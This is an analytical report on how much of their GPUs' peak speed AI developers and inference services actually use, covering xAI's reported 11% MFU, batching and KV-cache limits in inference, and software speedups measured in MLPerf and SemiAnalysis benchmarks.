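xAI has about 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs, among the most of any AI developer. In 2026 The Information reported that xAI's MFU had been around 11% in the preceding weeks, citing a person who had seen the figure in an internal memo that Business Insider had reported on earlier. A researcher at a rival company told The Information that 11% was appallingly low, though most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to get past 40%.

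Some outlets misread the 11% figure as the share of chips in use, including Wccftech in *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*. If the other 89% had been idle, the chips in use would have had to run at 100% of their peak speed to produce an 11% average. No H100 does that, since even plain matrix multiplication reaches only about 80%. The average would be 11% if every chip ran at 11% of peak, or if half were idle and the rest ran at 22%. Knowing which is closer to the truth would require xAI's allocation rate, which the reports don't give.

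Wccftech also compares the 11% with 43% for Meta and 46% for Google. These match the published figures for Llama 3 (2024) and PaLM (2022), which were single, carefully tuned runs of dense models. The 11% is a company-wide figure, so NVIDIA's fleet average of 20% is a fairer comparison. By that standard, xAI got about half as much from its chips as NVIDIA did, rather than a quarter as much as Meta and Google. According to Wccftech, xAI is aiming for 50%.

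Reports about Colossus 1, xAI's first large data center, suggest some possible reasons for the low figure. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has rented the site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to use the site for its own Grok models. Signals took too long to travel between Colossus 1 and two other campuses more than 10 miles away, the network was ageing, and the site mixed several generations of NVIDIA chips.

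Mixing chip generations is a problem for synchronised training because the fastest chips wait for the slowest. If a job gave equal work to H100s and GB200s, and both ran at the same share of their 16-bit peak, the GB200s would be idle 60% of the time. Programmers can give the faster chips more work, but that makes the model harder to divide. Mixing generations is much less of a problem when the chips run trained models in small, separate groups.

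Tom's Hardware mentions a simpler possible reason for the rental: Colossus 1 may have had more capacity than Grok's users needed. None of these reports shows that Colossus 1's problems caused the 11%, and the rental made chips that one company couldn't use well useful to another.

### How many chips have nothing to do?

Lablup cites an analysis of Microsoft's production clusters that found a median GPU utilisation of about 52%. This is probably the figure shown by monitoring software rather than MFU, so the share of peak speed achieved was almost certainly lower.

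Companies that don't develop AI models seem to use their chips even less. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), a September survey, 81% of enterprises running AI in production said the GPUs they use are idle at least half the time. If the answers are accurate, the average enterprise's GPUs are idle at least 40% of the time, even if the other 19% have no idle time at all.

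The survey can't support much more than that. It had 102 qualified respondents, so its margin of error is at least 8 percentage points, and August's 80% is effectively the same result. Each enterprise counts equally, however many GPUs it has, so the 81% can't be turned into a share of the world's chips. Some respondents may also take "idle" to mean chips with no job, while others may take it to mean chips that hold a model in memory and wait for requests.

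The respondents' estimates of idle time are probably impressions rather than measurements. Only 10% of the enterprises had a figure for the return on their AI infrastructure that their finance team had approved, and 27% of those that answered couldn't say with confidence which of their models had open weights.

Cast AI measured average GPU utilisation at 5% in a report covering tens of thousands of clusters on the three largest cloud services, according to TechRadar's *5% utilization is a math fail*. Cast AI sells software for cutting cloud bills, so it gains from a low number, and its sample leaves out the companies that train the largest models. TechRadar's claim that firms pay for twenty times more capacity than they need doesn't follow from an average, because a service that needs all its chips for one hour a day has a utilisation of about 4%.

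Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and other services, so the estimate is not evidence of idle chips.

The same analysis does point to one real gap between chips sold and chips installed. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If a chip takes three months to go into service, about 16 million of those were working, and if it takes six months, about 12 million were. Multiplying total sales by peak speed would therefore overstate installed capacity by a quarter to two thirds. A steady delay doesn't slow long-run growth in installed capacity, and shortening the delay speeds growth up temporarily. CoreWeave, a cloud company, reported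 that its installation time fell from about three months to weeks during 2025.

### Why research uses chips less evenly than final runs

The final training run of a released model uses a small part of a developer's R&D compute budget. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share at 10% for OpenAI in 2024, 12% for the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23% for its competitor MiniMax. The rest pays for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never release.

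Experiments use chips unevenly. Researchers start many jobs at once, then study the results before deciding what to try next, a pattern The Information calls "bursty". Chips also sit idle while people debug jobs that crashed. Few teams tune the code for a test that runs for one afternoon, although tuning is soon worth the effort for a run that occupies thousands of chips for months.

A company's average MFU can be well below the figure it publishes for a final training run. Suppose final runs get 10% of the spending and reach 25% MFU, while everything else averages half that, counting idle time. The company's average is then about 14%, not far from xAI's 11%. The final runs also account for 18% of the operations, although they get 10% of the spending.

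No developer has published separate figures for research and final runs, so that example rests on guesses. Denain and Wu also assume their MFU values, which are 15% to 35% for pretraining and lower for reinforcement learning (5% to 20% in the text, 1% to 10% in the appendix).

Some idle capacity is worth paying for, because a nearly full cluster makes people wait. In the simplest textbook queue, one machine handles jobs of random length that arrive at random times. If the machine is busy for a share $\rho$ of the time, the average wait is $\rho/(1-\rho)$ times the average job length. At 80% utilization the average wait is 4 job lengths, and at 95% it is 19. Going from 80% to 95% therefore delivers 19% more compute but makes the wait nearly five times as long. Waits are shorter on a real cluster, which runs many jobs at once, but they also rise steeply as it fills up.

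Spare chips can also save more compute than they waste. Salpekar and colleagues found that without reserved GPUs, finding a replacement for a failed one could take up to five minutes. A five-minute stall on 100,000 GPUs wastes about 8,300 GPU-hours, while keeping 100 spares idle for the 18 minutes between failures wastes 30 GPU-hours. Solar Open's operators kept three of their 63 servers in reserve, which lowered their allocation rate by about 5% but let them replace a broken server without waiting for a repair.

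## How much of a chip's speed is used when a model answers requests?

A chip generating an answer for a single user runs at less than 1% of its peak arithmetic speed. A well-run service with thousands of users reaches around 10%, still well below a typical training run. Most of the gap comes from limited memory bandwidth, so software helps mainly by letting more users share each read from memory.

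### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference starts with prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt in one pass. For each token, it saves numbers called keys and values in the KV cache, because later tokens need them for attention. In the next stage, decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip has to read the model's parameters and the KV cache from memory again.

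During prefill, the chip reads a parameter once and uses it on thousands of prompt tokens. During decode for a single user, it does only two operations with each parameter it reads. By the roofline rule, arithmetic speed limits prefill and memory bandwidth limits decode.

Epoch AI's 2025 model of inference, which Erdil (2025) sets out in *Inference economics of language models*, begins with this formula for short prompts on one chip:

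$$\text{time per token} = \max\left(\frac{\text{bytes of parameters}}{\text{memory bandwidth}},\ \frac{2 \times N \times b}{\text{peak speed}}\right)$$

An H100 serving a single user with a 70-billion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, must read 70 GB from memory for each token. At 3.35 TB a second, this takes 20.9 milliseconds, so the user gets at most 48 tokens per second. The 140 billion operations per token would take only 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's 8-bit peak, so the arithmetic units are busy about 0.3% of the time. An H100 with ten times the arithmetic speed and the same memory bandwidth would generate tokens no faster.

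### How many users can share a chip?

When a chip runs several users' requests together, it reads the parameters once and uses them for everyone. In the example, reading and arithmetic take equally long at about 295 users. Each user would still get 48 tokens per second, and the chip would produce about 14,000 per second in total. Adding more users beyond that point slows everyone down without raising the total. With 16-bit numbers, the balance point is also 295 users on an H100 but 153 on the older A100, so the newer chip needs more simultaneous users to use its full arithmetic speed.

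In practice, the stored context fills the memory long before that. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) uses the design of Llama 2 70B, which stores about 330 KB per token of context. The model takes up 70 GB of an H100's 80 GB of memory, which leaves room for about 30,000 tokens, or 30 users with 1,000 tokens each. The chip then reads 80 GB per step instead of 70, so each user gets 42 tokens per second, and the arithmetic units reach about 9% of their peak.

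Spreading the model over eight H100s leaves 570 GB for context, enough for 295 users with about 5,900 tokens each. The chips must then read all 640 GB to generate one token for each user, so their arithmetic units are still busy only about 11% of the time, not counting the work of attention.

Mixture-of-experts models need even more users. DeepSeek-V3 activates 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). With many users, almost every expert has some work at each step, so the chips read all the parameters but use only a small share of them for each user. That raises the balance point 18-fold, to about 5,400 users. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) cites measurements by the search company Perplexity in which each server's output rose as more servers ran the model together.

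### Keeping the batch full

Answers differ in length, which wastes places in a batch. If one answer takes 10 tokens and another takes 500, a simple program leaves the short answer's place empty for 490 steps. Continuous batching removes finished answers after every step and lets waiting requests take their places. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts output with this method at 1.5 to 3 times the output without it.

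Continuous batching depends on paged context memory. The length of an answer isn't known in advance, so a simple program reserves space for the longest possible answer. If it reserves space for 4,000 tokens per request and the average request uses 1,000, three quarters of the space stays empty. Paging allocates memory in small blocks as the text grows and frees them when the answer ends. The gain of 1.5 to 3 times probably includes the benefit of paging, since the *Guide* treats paging as essential to continuous batching.

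Programs can also adjust the batch size, the number of users they serve at once, as they run. *Optimizing LLM Inference Throughput via Memory-aware and SLA-constrained Dynamic Batching* (2025) reports 8% to 28% more output from adjusting the batch size to suit the available memory than from keeping it fixed in vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program.

### Separating prefill from decode

A long prompt can delay the answers to other requests. In tests for *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), long prompts made the slowest 1% of decode times about 4.9 times as long. One remedy is to cut the prompt into chunks and add one to each decode step, which also uses arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle. The other is to run prefill and decode on separate chips and send the stored context across the network.

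Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prefill-Decode Aggregation or Disaggregation?*, simulated Llama 2 70B on A100s with 12 requests arriving per second. The better of the two designs depended on which delays users would tolerate.

| Longest acceptable wait for the first token | Longest acceptable time per later token | On time, phases on the same chips | On time, phases on separate chips |
|---|---|---|---|
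| 5 seconds | 250 milliseconds | 97% | 42% |
| 16 seconds | 60 milliseconds | 7% | 98% |
| 6 seconds | 100 milliseconds | 16% | 50% |

When every chip can read prompts (prefill), answers start quickly but then arrive with pauses. Using separate chips for prefill and for generating the answer keeps the output steady, but fewer chips read prompts, so users wait longer for the answer to begin. A hybrid that moves requests between the two groups of chips served up to 77% more requests on time than existing systems.

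Other reported gains are larger. *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (2026) cites 1.4 times the output at 20% lower cost for the Splitwise system, and 7.4 times as many requests within the delay limits for DistServe. It also warns that separating the phases doesn't raise output by itself, because gains like these come from the whole configuration. Separation can also make a server much slower. In the test in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, 30 short requests were still unfinished after six minutes on a single server with the phases separated, although the same server handled the same load in seconds with the phases together.

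In NVIDIA's simulations in *Beyond the Buzz* (Mitra, Borkar and colleagues, 2025), separating prefill from decode helped most with large models and long prompts. The best ratio of prefill chips to decode chips also changed with the speed users wanted, so a fixed split does badly. *Taming the Chaos* (2025) describes a production system that adjusts how many of each chip it uses as demand changes, which cut GPU use by 41%.

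### Guessing several tokens ahead

Speculative decoding uses a small, fast model to guess the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. Suppose the small model guesses four tokens and each has an 80% chance of being right. Each pass of the large model, which reads its parameters once, then yields about three tokens on average instead of one. The large model also does arithmetic for guesses it rejects, which adds almost no time when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle but slows other users' requests once the batch is large.

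*Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in vLLM on H100s. *AgentSpec* (2026) tested a coding agent, and *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) cites an earlier vLLM test.

| Test | Speedup with a small batch | Speedup with a large batch |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 1.73 (1 request) | 1.21 (128 requests) |
| Liu and colleagues, 70 billion parameters | 1.96 (1 request) | 1.72 (32 requests) |
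| *AgentSpec*, coding agent, 8 billion parameters | over 2.5 (1 request) | below 1 (more than 32 requests) |
| Earlier vLLM test | 1.3 (2 requests) | 0.7 (48 requests) |

Researchers often quote speedups for a single request, which are a poor guide to speedups on a busy service. Speedups don't have to shrink under load, though. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* reports speedups of 1.4 to 2 times at large batch sizes after developers tuned the serving software.

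### Speed per user against total output

A provider can write each answer faster by spreading the model over more chips, so that each chip has less to read. But the exchanges between chips that create the latency wall in training also limit this speed. In Erdil's model, each exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds, plus about 4 to launch a routine. With four exchanges per layer, an 80-layer model spends 3.5 milliseconds per token on them, which caps it at about 290 tokens per second even if reading and arithmetic took no time. Smaller batches shorten the exchanges, but then fewer users share the cost of the chips.

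Erdil's model gives the cost per token at each speed, and the provider chooses the speed. The model fitted 2024 market data if customers valued a token in proportion to the cube of its speed, so that doubling the speed made a token worth eight times as much. Under that assumption, the best setup for Llama 3 70B with 16-bit numbers was eight H100s serving 127 users at 69 tokens per second each, at a cost of $0.52 per million tokens. This setup uses about 15% of the chips' 16-bit peak. Erdil expects prefill, which processes the input tokens, to reach 50% of peak or more, which roughly explains why OpenAI charged several times as much for output tokens as for input tokens.

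Faster chips have done little to speed up a single answer. The table gives the highest modeled speed for Llama 3 70B on any number of chips, with 8-bit parameters and no speculative decoding.

| Chip | 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Highest speed per user (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | 0.90 | 105 |
| A100 | 312 | 2.04 | 132 |
| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 152 |

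Peak speed rose almost eightfold from the V100 to the H100, but the highest speed per user rose by 45%. At a fixed cost per token, each new chip generation produced answers about 25% faster.

At a fixed speed per user, however, the cost can fall greatly. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* gives the cost per million tokens, counting input and output together.

| Speed per user | H100 | GB300 | Ratio |
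|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens per second | $1.19 | $0.08 | 15 |
| 70 tokens per second | $4.20 | $0.18 | 23 |

By Epoch AI's count of bit-operations, the GB300 offers only 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar. Its measured gain in this test was several times larger than the advertised one, so overhead did not reduce it. As in DeepSeek-V3's training, the rack of 72 linked chips probably explains much of the difference, but number format and tuning may also contribute. The H100 fell further behind as the required response speed increased.

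### DeepSeek's service over one day

*DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) gives unusually detailed figures for 24 hours of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 service in late February 2025. The service occupied 226.75 servers on average and 278 at its peak, each with eight H800s, the version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China. At $2 per GPU-hour, the day cost $87,072.

DeepSeek's servers handled 608 billion input tokens and wrote 168 billion output tokens in one day. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reports that 56% of the input tokens came from context stored on disk, so the chips didn't have to process them, and that users received 20 to 22 tokens per second. Each prefill server handled about 73,700 input tokens per second, including stored ones, and each decode server wrote about 14,800 output tokens per second. At those rates, the day's work needs about 95 servers for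 prefill and 131 for decode, and the total of about 226 matches the average DeepSeek reported.

Each token that the model actually processes takes about 74 billion operations, leaving out attention. From these figures, we can estimate that decode ran at about 7% of the chips' 8-bit peak, prefill at about 15%, and the whole service at about 10%. DeepSeek calculated that the service would still have made a profit of 545% over cost, with revenue of $562,027, if every token had been billed at R1's prices.

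*Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (LMSYS, 2025) reports that an open-source group later ran the model on 96 H100s and reached 22,300 output tokens per second per server. That is about 50% more than DeepSeek's figure, but the test used prompts of only 2,000 tokens, while DeepSeek's average stored context was almost 5,000.

### Busy days and quiet nights

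DeepSeek ran the service on all 278 servers during the day and moved some to research and training when demand fell at night. If it had kept them all on the service around the clock, an average of 18% would have been surplus.

Demand for some services varies much more. *Cap-and-Track* (2026) describes an internal text classifier that needed 25 H100s on average over three months, but 99 in its busiest hour. A fleet sized for that hour would be three-quarters idle on average. Adding and removing chips automatically helps only if demand changes slowly. *MOLT* (2026) notes that the memory a service needs can change within seconds, while adding capacity takes minutes, so platforms deliberately leave some slack. One platform aims for 60% GPU utilisation by default.

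*ROSE* (2026) measured an average of 18.9% utilisation for the GPUs' processors in services that keep enough chips for peak demand, though this isn't the same measure as MFU. Rarely used models also leave chips idle, because each one holds chips while it waits for requests. *ModelLess* (2026) found that a system could have released 47.8% of the GPU time in a week of such traffic by freeing chips after a minute without requests.

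Operators can fill quiet hours with work that has no deadline. *ROSE* uses spare capacity on serving chips to run practice attempts for reinforcement learning, and *MOLT* uses it to fine-tune models. Providers can also shift demand to quieter hours. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic did this by cutting quotas in peak hours and rewarding use outside them. These measures raise the allocation rate, even if the speed of each answer stays the same.

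### Long contexts and agents

One read of the parameters can serve many users, but each user's context must be read separately. Mistral Large 2 stores about 360 KB per token of context, so with a 100,000-token context the chips read 36 GB for every token they write. One H100 has enough memory bandwidth for about 90 tokens per second across all users. Erdil estimates that at $2 an hour per H100, reading the context alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens.

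In such a model, attention does at most 12 operations per byte of context, about 4% of the operations per byte an H100 needs to reach its peak speed. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its context to about 60 KB per token, which quadruples the arithmetic in attention but cuts memory reads by far more. Epoch AI estimates that the world's Blackwell chips could generate 20 billion tokens per second running a trillion-parameter model with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts.

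Agents make long contexts normal because they call a model after every step and add the results to its context. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 recorded sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. In a typical step, the model reused 119,000 stored tokens, read 875 new ones and wrote 214. At the providers' list prices, the stored tokens made up 59.5% of the cost and the output only 11.2%.

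Keeping the context in memory between steps also takes up a lot of memory. In Microsoft's Deep Research agent, Arya and colleagues found that the typical context grew from 10,000 tokens to 68,000 by a session's 30th call. The model was running for only 5.6% of the time that the chips would have held the context. Holding every open session's context at its largest would take an estimated 502 TB, the memory of about 6,300 H100s. Discarding contexts after an idle hour would cut that 3.6-fold, while raising the share of calls that must reprocess their context only from 4.07% to 4.53%.

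### Why MFU is a poor measure for inference

A service can raise its MFU by doing unnecessary work. Without stored context, the chips in Zhu and colleagues' sessions would have had to process 54.9 billion input tokens instead of 2.3 billion. MFU would have been higher because prefill keeps arithmetic units busy, but the developers would have received the same answers. A provider can also raise MFU by putting more users in each batch, which makes all of them wait longer.

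Tokens per second per chip, at a stated speed per user, is a better measure because it counts what users receive. The comparison also has to hold constant the model, the length of prompts and answers, and the share of input that comes from stored context. SemiAnalysis does this for agents with AgentX, a test that replays real coding sessions instead of fixed-length prompts and is described in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*.

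Cost per token at a stated speed is more useful to buyers because it lets them compare chips with different prices and power needs. But it also falls when a chipmaker cuts its profit margin, so tokens per second per chip is a better measure of how much of a hardware gain reaches users.

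## How much speed does later software recover from the same chips?

Later software makes a chip roughly 1.3 to 2.4 times as fast on the same model within a year. Once engineers have tuned a model for a few years, further gains are small. When developers release a model with a new design, engineers have to redo much of the tuning, even on older chips.

### One chip in successive MLPerf rounds

MLPerf is a set of speed tests from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes new rounds several times a year. The training tests measure how long a system takes to bring a model to a fixed quality. The inference tests measure tokens per second, with a limit on delay in the "server" tests but not in the "offline" ones. In the DeepSeek-R1 server test, for example, the first token must arrive within 2 seconds and each later one within 80 milliseconds.

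DeepSeek-R1 joined the inference tests in September 2025, so three rounds now cover a full year. NVIDIA published the per-chip speeds for the first round. The later speeds come from its report on the April round and two editions of its results page, the Chinese *数据中心深度学习产品性能中心* for April and the English *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* for September.

| Chip and test (tokens per second per chip) | September 2025 | April 2026 | September 2026 | Gain over the year |
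|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, offline | 4,024 | 6,752 | 7,261 | 1.8 |
| GB200, server | 2,327 | 4,668 | 5,550 | 2.4 |
| GB300, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 9,393 | 1.6 |
| GB300, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 7,042 | 2.4 |

The GB200's offline speed rose 68% between the first two rounds and 8% between the next two. Between NVIDIA's April test of 288 GB300s and the September results on the same number of chips, speed rose 8% offline and 30% in the server test. The GB300 seems to slow down if the September figures, which come from four racks, are compared with April's best ones, which come from single racks.

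The GB300's 2.8-fold server gain by April combines two improvements of about equal size. The chips generated tokens 1.68 times as fast offline, where delay doesn't matter. They also kept 82% of their offline speed under the server test's delay limits, up from 50%. NVIDIA credits faster and fused routines and better balancing of prompts between chips.

Some of the gain depends on who does the tuning. The 8,064 tokens per second came from Nebius, a cloud company. CoreWeave, a competitor, ran the same model on the same chip in the same round and reached 5,574, so Nebius was 45% faster.

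Speeds on older tests change much less. MLPerf introduced its Llama 2 70B test in early 2024, and offline speed per chip on it changed by less than 2% between April and September 2026 on the B200, GB200 and GB300. Over the same months, eight B300s became 1.7 times as fast on Qwen3-VL, which MLPerf added only in April, although different companies submitted the April and September results.

Software gains seem to depend more on the age of the test than on the age of the chip. The H100 came out in 2022, but when Llama 2 70B was still a fairly new test, NVIDIA reported that software had raised the H100's speed on it by up to 50% in the year to April 2025. NVIDIA had measured a gain of only 5% to 12% over the first few months of those twelve, so gains don't always shrink steadily over time.

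MLPerf's rules allow submitters to use shorter number formats as long as the model keeps 99% of the accuracy it has with 16-bit numbers. Part of a speed gain between rounds can therefore come from a shorter format rather than from better code.

### Training gains, with formats and system size separated

In June 2026, NVIDIA reported that the GB300's speed in training DeepSeek-V3 had risen 27% in three months, from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion FLOP/s per chip. That raised it from about 26% to 33% of the chip's 8-bit peak. NVIDIA also lists the effects of several of its changes on the whole run.

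| Change | Gain for the whole run |
|---|---|
| Recording complete training steps, so that the CPU no longer launches each routine, and fusing small routines | more than 8% |
| Faster routing of tokens to experts | 5% |
| Sending traffic between experts while the chips calculate | 8% |
| Dividing work more evenly among pipeline stages | 4% |

These four gains multiply to about 27%, which is the whole improvement. But NVIDIA also moved the attention calculation from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which must have added something. The items probably overlap, or NVIDIA measured them from different starting points, so we can't tell from these figures how much the format change contributed. The change in the first row sped up GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller mixture-of-experts model, by 93%. That fits the earlier finding that launch delays take up more of the time in small models.

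Faster MLPerf training records can come mostly from bigger systems rather than better software. In November 2025, the record for Llama 3.1 405B was 10 minutes on 5,120 Blackwell chips, according to NVIDIA. In June 2026 it fell to 7.07 minutes, but on 8,192 chips. Total chip time rose 13%, from 51,200 chip-minutes to 57,900. Adapting Llama 2 70B to a new task took 0.40 minutes on 512 chips in both rounds.

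The H100 has the longest training history. NVIDIA reported that 512 H100s trained GPT-3 27% faster in 2024 than a year earlier, at 904 trillion FLOP/s per chip. That is 91% of the H100's 16-bit peak, above the 80% reached with plain 16-bit matrix multiplication, so much of the arithmetic must have used 8-bit numbers. NVIDIA also changed how the chip divides its power. In the next round of tests, in late 2024, NVIDIA's *Peak Training* reported a total speedup of 1.3 times since the GPT-3 test began, so the H100 had gained almost nothing since the previous round.

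### Who submits results

Chipmakers and their customers choose which tests to enter. NVIDIA was the only maker to submit results for every model in April 2026. Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* reports that AMD skipped the DeepSeek-R1 test in that round, and that Google last submitted a TPU in April 2025. The Decoder reports that Cerebras, which makes specialised inference chips, was also absent. By September, AMD had entered the DeepSeek-R1 test, according to AMD's *Posts tagged MLPerf*.

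Each maker also describes its own results. MLCommons prints the submitters' statements in its *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) and warns that they don't reflect its views. NVIDIA's headline for April was "up to 2.7X", but the other three gains it listed for the GB300 ranged from 1.2X to 1.7X.

Deadlines also affect MLPerf results. AMD kept tuning its entry in a video-generation test after April's deadline and then reached 111% of the B200's offline speed, a figure MLCommons hasn't verified, according to Digital Terminal's *AMD Instinct MI355X Achieves Over 1M Tokens/Sec in MLPerf 6.0 AI Benchmark*. MLPerf therefore measures what expert teams achieve by a certain date, and most customers get less.

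SemiAnalysis's open benchmark avoids some of these problems by repeating its tests every night with public software. It began in October 2025 as InferenceMAX and later became InferenceX. Each test varies the number of simultaneous users, which gives a curve of total output against speed per user instead of a single score (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025, *InferenceMAX*).

But AMD and NVIDIA have some influence on the benchmark, because they supply hardware and recommend settings. Before the launch, AMD noticed that NVIDIA's DeepSeek setup included a warm-up phase and its own did not. Both companies and SemiAnalysis then agreed to ban warm-ups and make the test up to five times longer.

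### How a routine gets faster without new hardware

The best-known example is FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022. For 8,192 tokens, attention produces a table of 67 million scores, one for each pair of tokens, which takes up 134 MB at 16 bits per score. The usual routine wrote this table to the chip's main memory, read it back to rescale the scores, and read it again to combine the results.

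Moving the table takes longer than calculating it. If the model represents each token with 64 numbers for this comparison, an H100 needs about 9 microseconds at peak speed to calculate the scores, but 40 microseconds to read the table from memory once. FlashAttention divides the table into blocks that fit in the memory inside the processor. It calculates one block of scores, uses them, adds the result to a running total and discards the block. This gives the same answer without writing the full table to main memory.

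FlashAttention also shows that a well-tuned routine can run less efficiently on a new chip. Its second version reached 50% to 73% of peak speed on the A100 but only about 35% on the H100. A third version, written for the H100's new instructions, reached 75% of the H100's peak in 2024, two years after the chip came out.

TileRT, a recent open-source program, applies the same idea to the whole decode stage. An ordinary serving program launches thousands of routines, and each one writes its intermediate results to main memory for the next to read. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* explain that TileRT turns the entire model into one program that the CPU launches once. Intermediate results stay inside the processor, and different parts of the chip load data, calculate and communicate at the same time.

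In SemiAnalysis's August 2026 tests, eight B200s running TileRT generated 340 tokens per second for a single user of GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model. The fastest ordinary setup with 8-bit numbers reached 114, even though it used the newer B300. Eight B200s can read 64 TB of memory per second and must read about 42 GB per token, so memory bandwidth would allow about 1,500 tokens per second. Most of the gap between 340 and 1,500 comes from delays between steps.

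TileRT's speed has large drawbacks. Each group of eight chips serves one user at a time, and programmers have to rebuild the program for every new model design. A GB300 setup that served 12 users at 154 tokens per second each produced about 50% more total output per chip than TileRT.

### One routine against the whole run

A large speedup of one routine can barely change the total running time. Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup when a routine that takes a share $p$ of the time becomes $s$ times as fast:

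$$\text{overall speedup} = \frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/s}$$

If a routine takes 10% of the time and becomes five times as fast, the whole program runs 1.09 times as fast. If the routine took no time, the program would run only 1.11 times as fast.

NVIDIA engineers working on DeepSeek-V3 made the routines that assign tokens to experts five times as fast, but this and some related changes sped up training by only 5%. Even if the whole 5% came from those routines, they took no more than 6% of training time beforehand.

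The same arithmetic applies to AI systems that tune AI software. In 2025, Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests select the best ones. It sped up a matrix routine used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so the routine must have taken about 5% of that time. AlphaEvolve also sped up a FlashAttention routine by up to 32.5%, but that figure doesn't measure the speedup of a complete run.

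The evidence for 2026 is less direct. ForgeTrain, in which AI writes training software, raised the MFU it required, but only for a very small model. SemiAnalysis reports that AI coding agents speed up tuning when they can follow a known pattern, but that new kinds of optimisation still need an expert. It adds that programs like TileRT are harder for agents to improve, because with one huge routine they have less information about which part is slow.

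Small gains can still add up. Suppose a program consists of ten routines that each take 10% of the time, and engineers double the speed of one after another. The first improvement speeds up the program by 5% and the last by 10%, because the other nine routines are already faster. Together, the ten improvements make the program twice as fast. Similarly, NVIDIA found that uneven pipeline stages became a bigger problem as its other routines got faster.

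### The same models on other makers' chips

AMD's MI355X and NVIDIA's B200 have about the same advertised speed and memory bandwidth, so testing both is a fair way to compare the two companies' software. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compared them in February 2026 on DeepSeek-R1, using SGLang, an open-source serving program.

On a single server with 8-bit numbers, AMD's MI355X gave more output for its cost than Nvidia's B200. With prefill and decode on separate chips, the two were about equal. When the tests also used 4-bit numbers, the MI355X fell far behind. Each of AMD's software improvements worked reasonably well alone, but they ran poorly in combination. At high speeds per user, separating prefill and decode made the MI355X slower, although theoretical models predicted a large gain.

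Software gains can be larger for newly released models. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, vLLM and SGLang ran it on NVIDIA's chips immediately, but Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, found that AMD's MI355X produced only 1 to 2 tokens per second per user on the first day. After 26 days of work by AMD's engineers, the chip's total output had risen more than 100-fold, from 20 to 2,256 tokens per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX*.

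The switch from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers on AMD's chip can explain a factor of about two. Nearly all the rest came from replacing slow general-purpose routines with ones written for the chip, so a 100-fold gain mostly reflects how slow the first version was. In a SemiAnalysis test that used 8-bit numbers throughout, the MI355X's highest output with another model, Qwen3.5, grew about fivefold between February and May.

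NVIDIA's own serving program, TensorRT-LLM, also failed on V4 Pro. One routine was written for models that represent each token with 4,096 numbers, but V4 Pro uses 7,168. NVIDIA's engineers removed the error message instead of fixing the routine, and for more than a week the program produced invalid text without reporting an error. SemiAnalysis wrote the fix for the routine.

Huawei had working software for DeepSeek's V4 Pro on its Ascend 950DT chips the day the model was released, and DeepSeek served part of its own traffic on them. When V3 and R1 came out, only NVIDIA's software was ready. Early support doesn't show that the chips are fast, and Shan and colleagues hadn't yet run the Ascend through the same test as NVIDIA's chips.

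The effect of later software on the speed of Google's TPUs is also hard to judge. Summarizing its TPU tests, SemiAnalysis reports up to 50% better performance per dollar, but that figure depends on chip prices as well as software.

Software updates can quickly change which chip ranks higher. In August 2026, the MI355X matched the B200 in performance per dollar on one measure of latency until an update to vLLM changed the result. On another model, GLM 5.3, SemiAnalysis found NVIDIA's chips up to five times cheaper per token at 150 tokens per second per user with SGLang, while AMD's chips running the company's own serving program beat the GB300 at some other speeds.

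### Do launch figures understate new chips?

Early figures understate a new chip's speed, especially relative to an older chip whose software has already matured. In September 2025, the GB200 ran DeepSeek-R1 offline 3.2 times as fast as the H200. A year later, the GB200 ran at 5.8 times the H200's September 2025 speed. The advertised speed ratio is about 5 when each chip uses its shortest number format, so later software made up the entire early shortfall.

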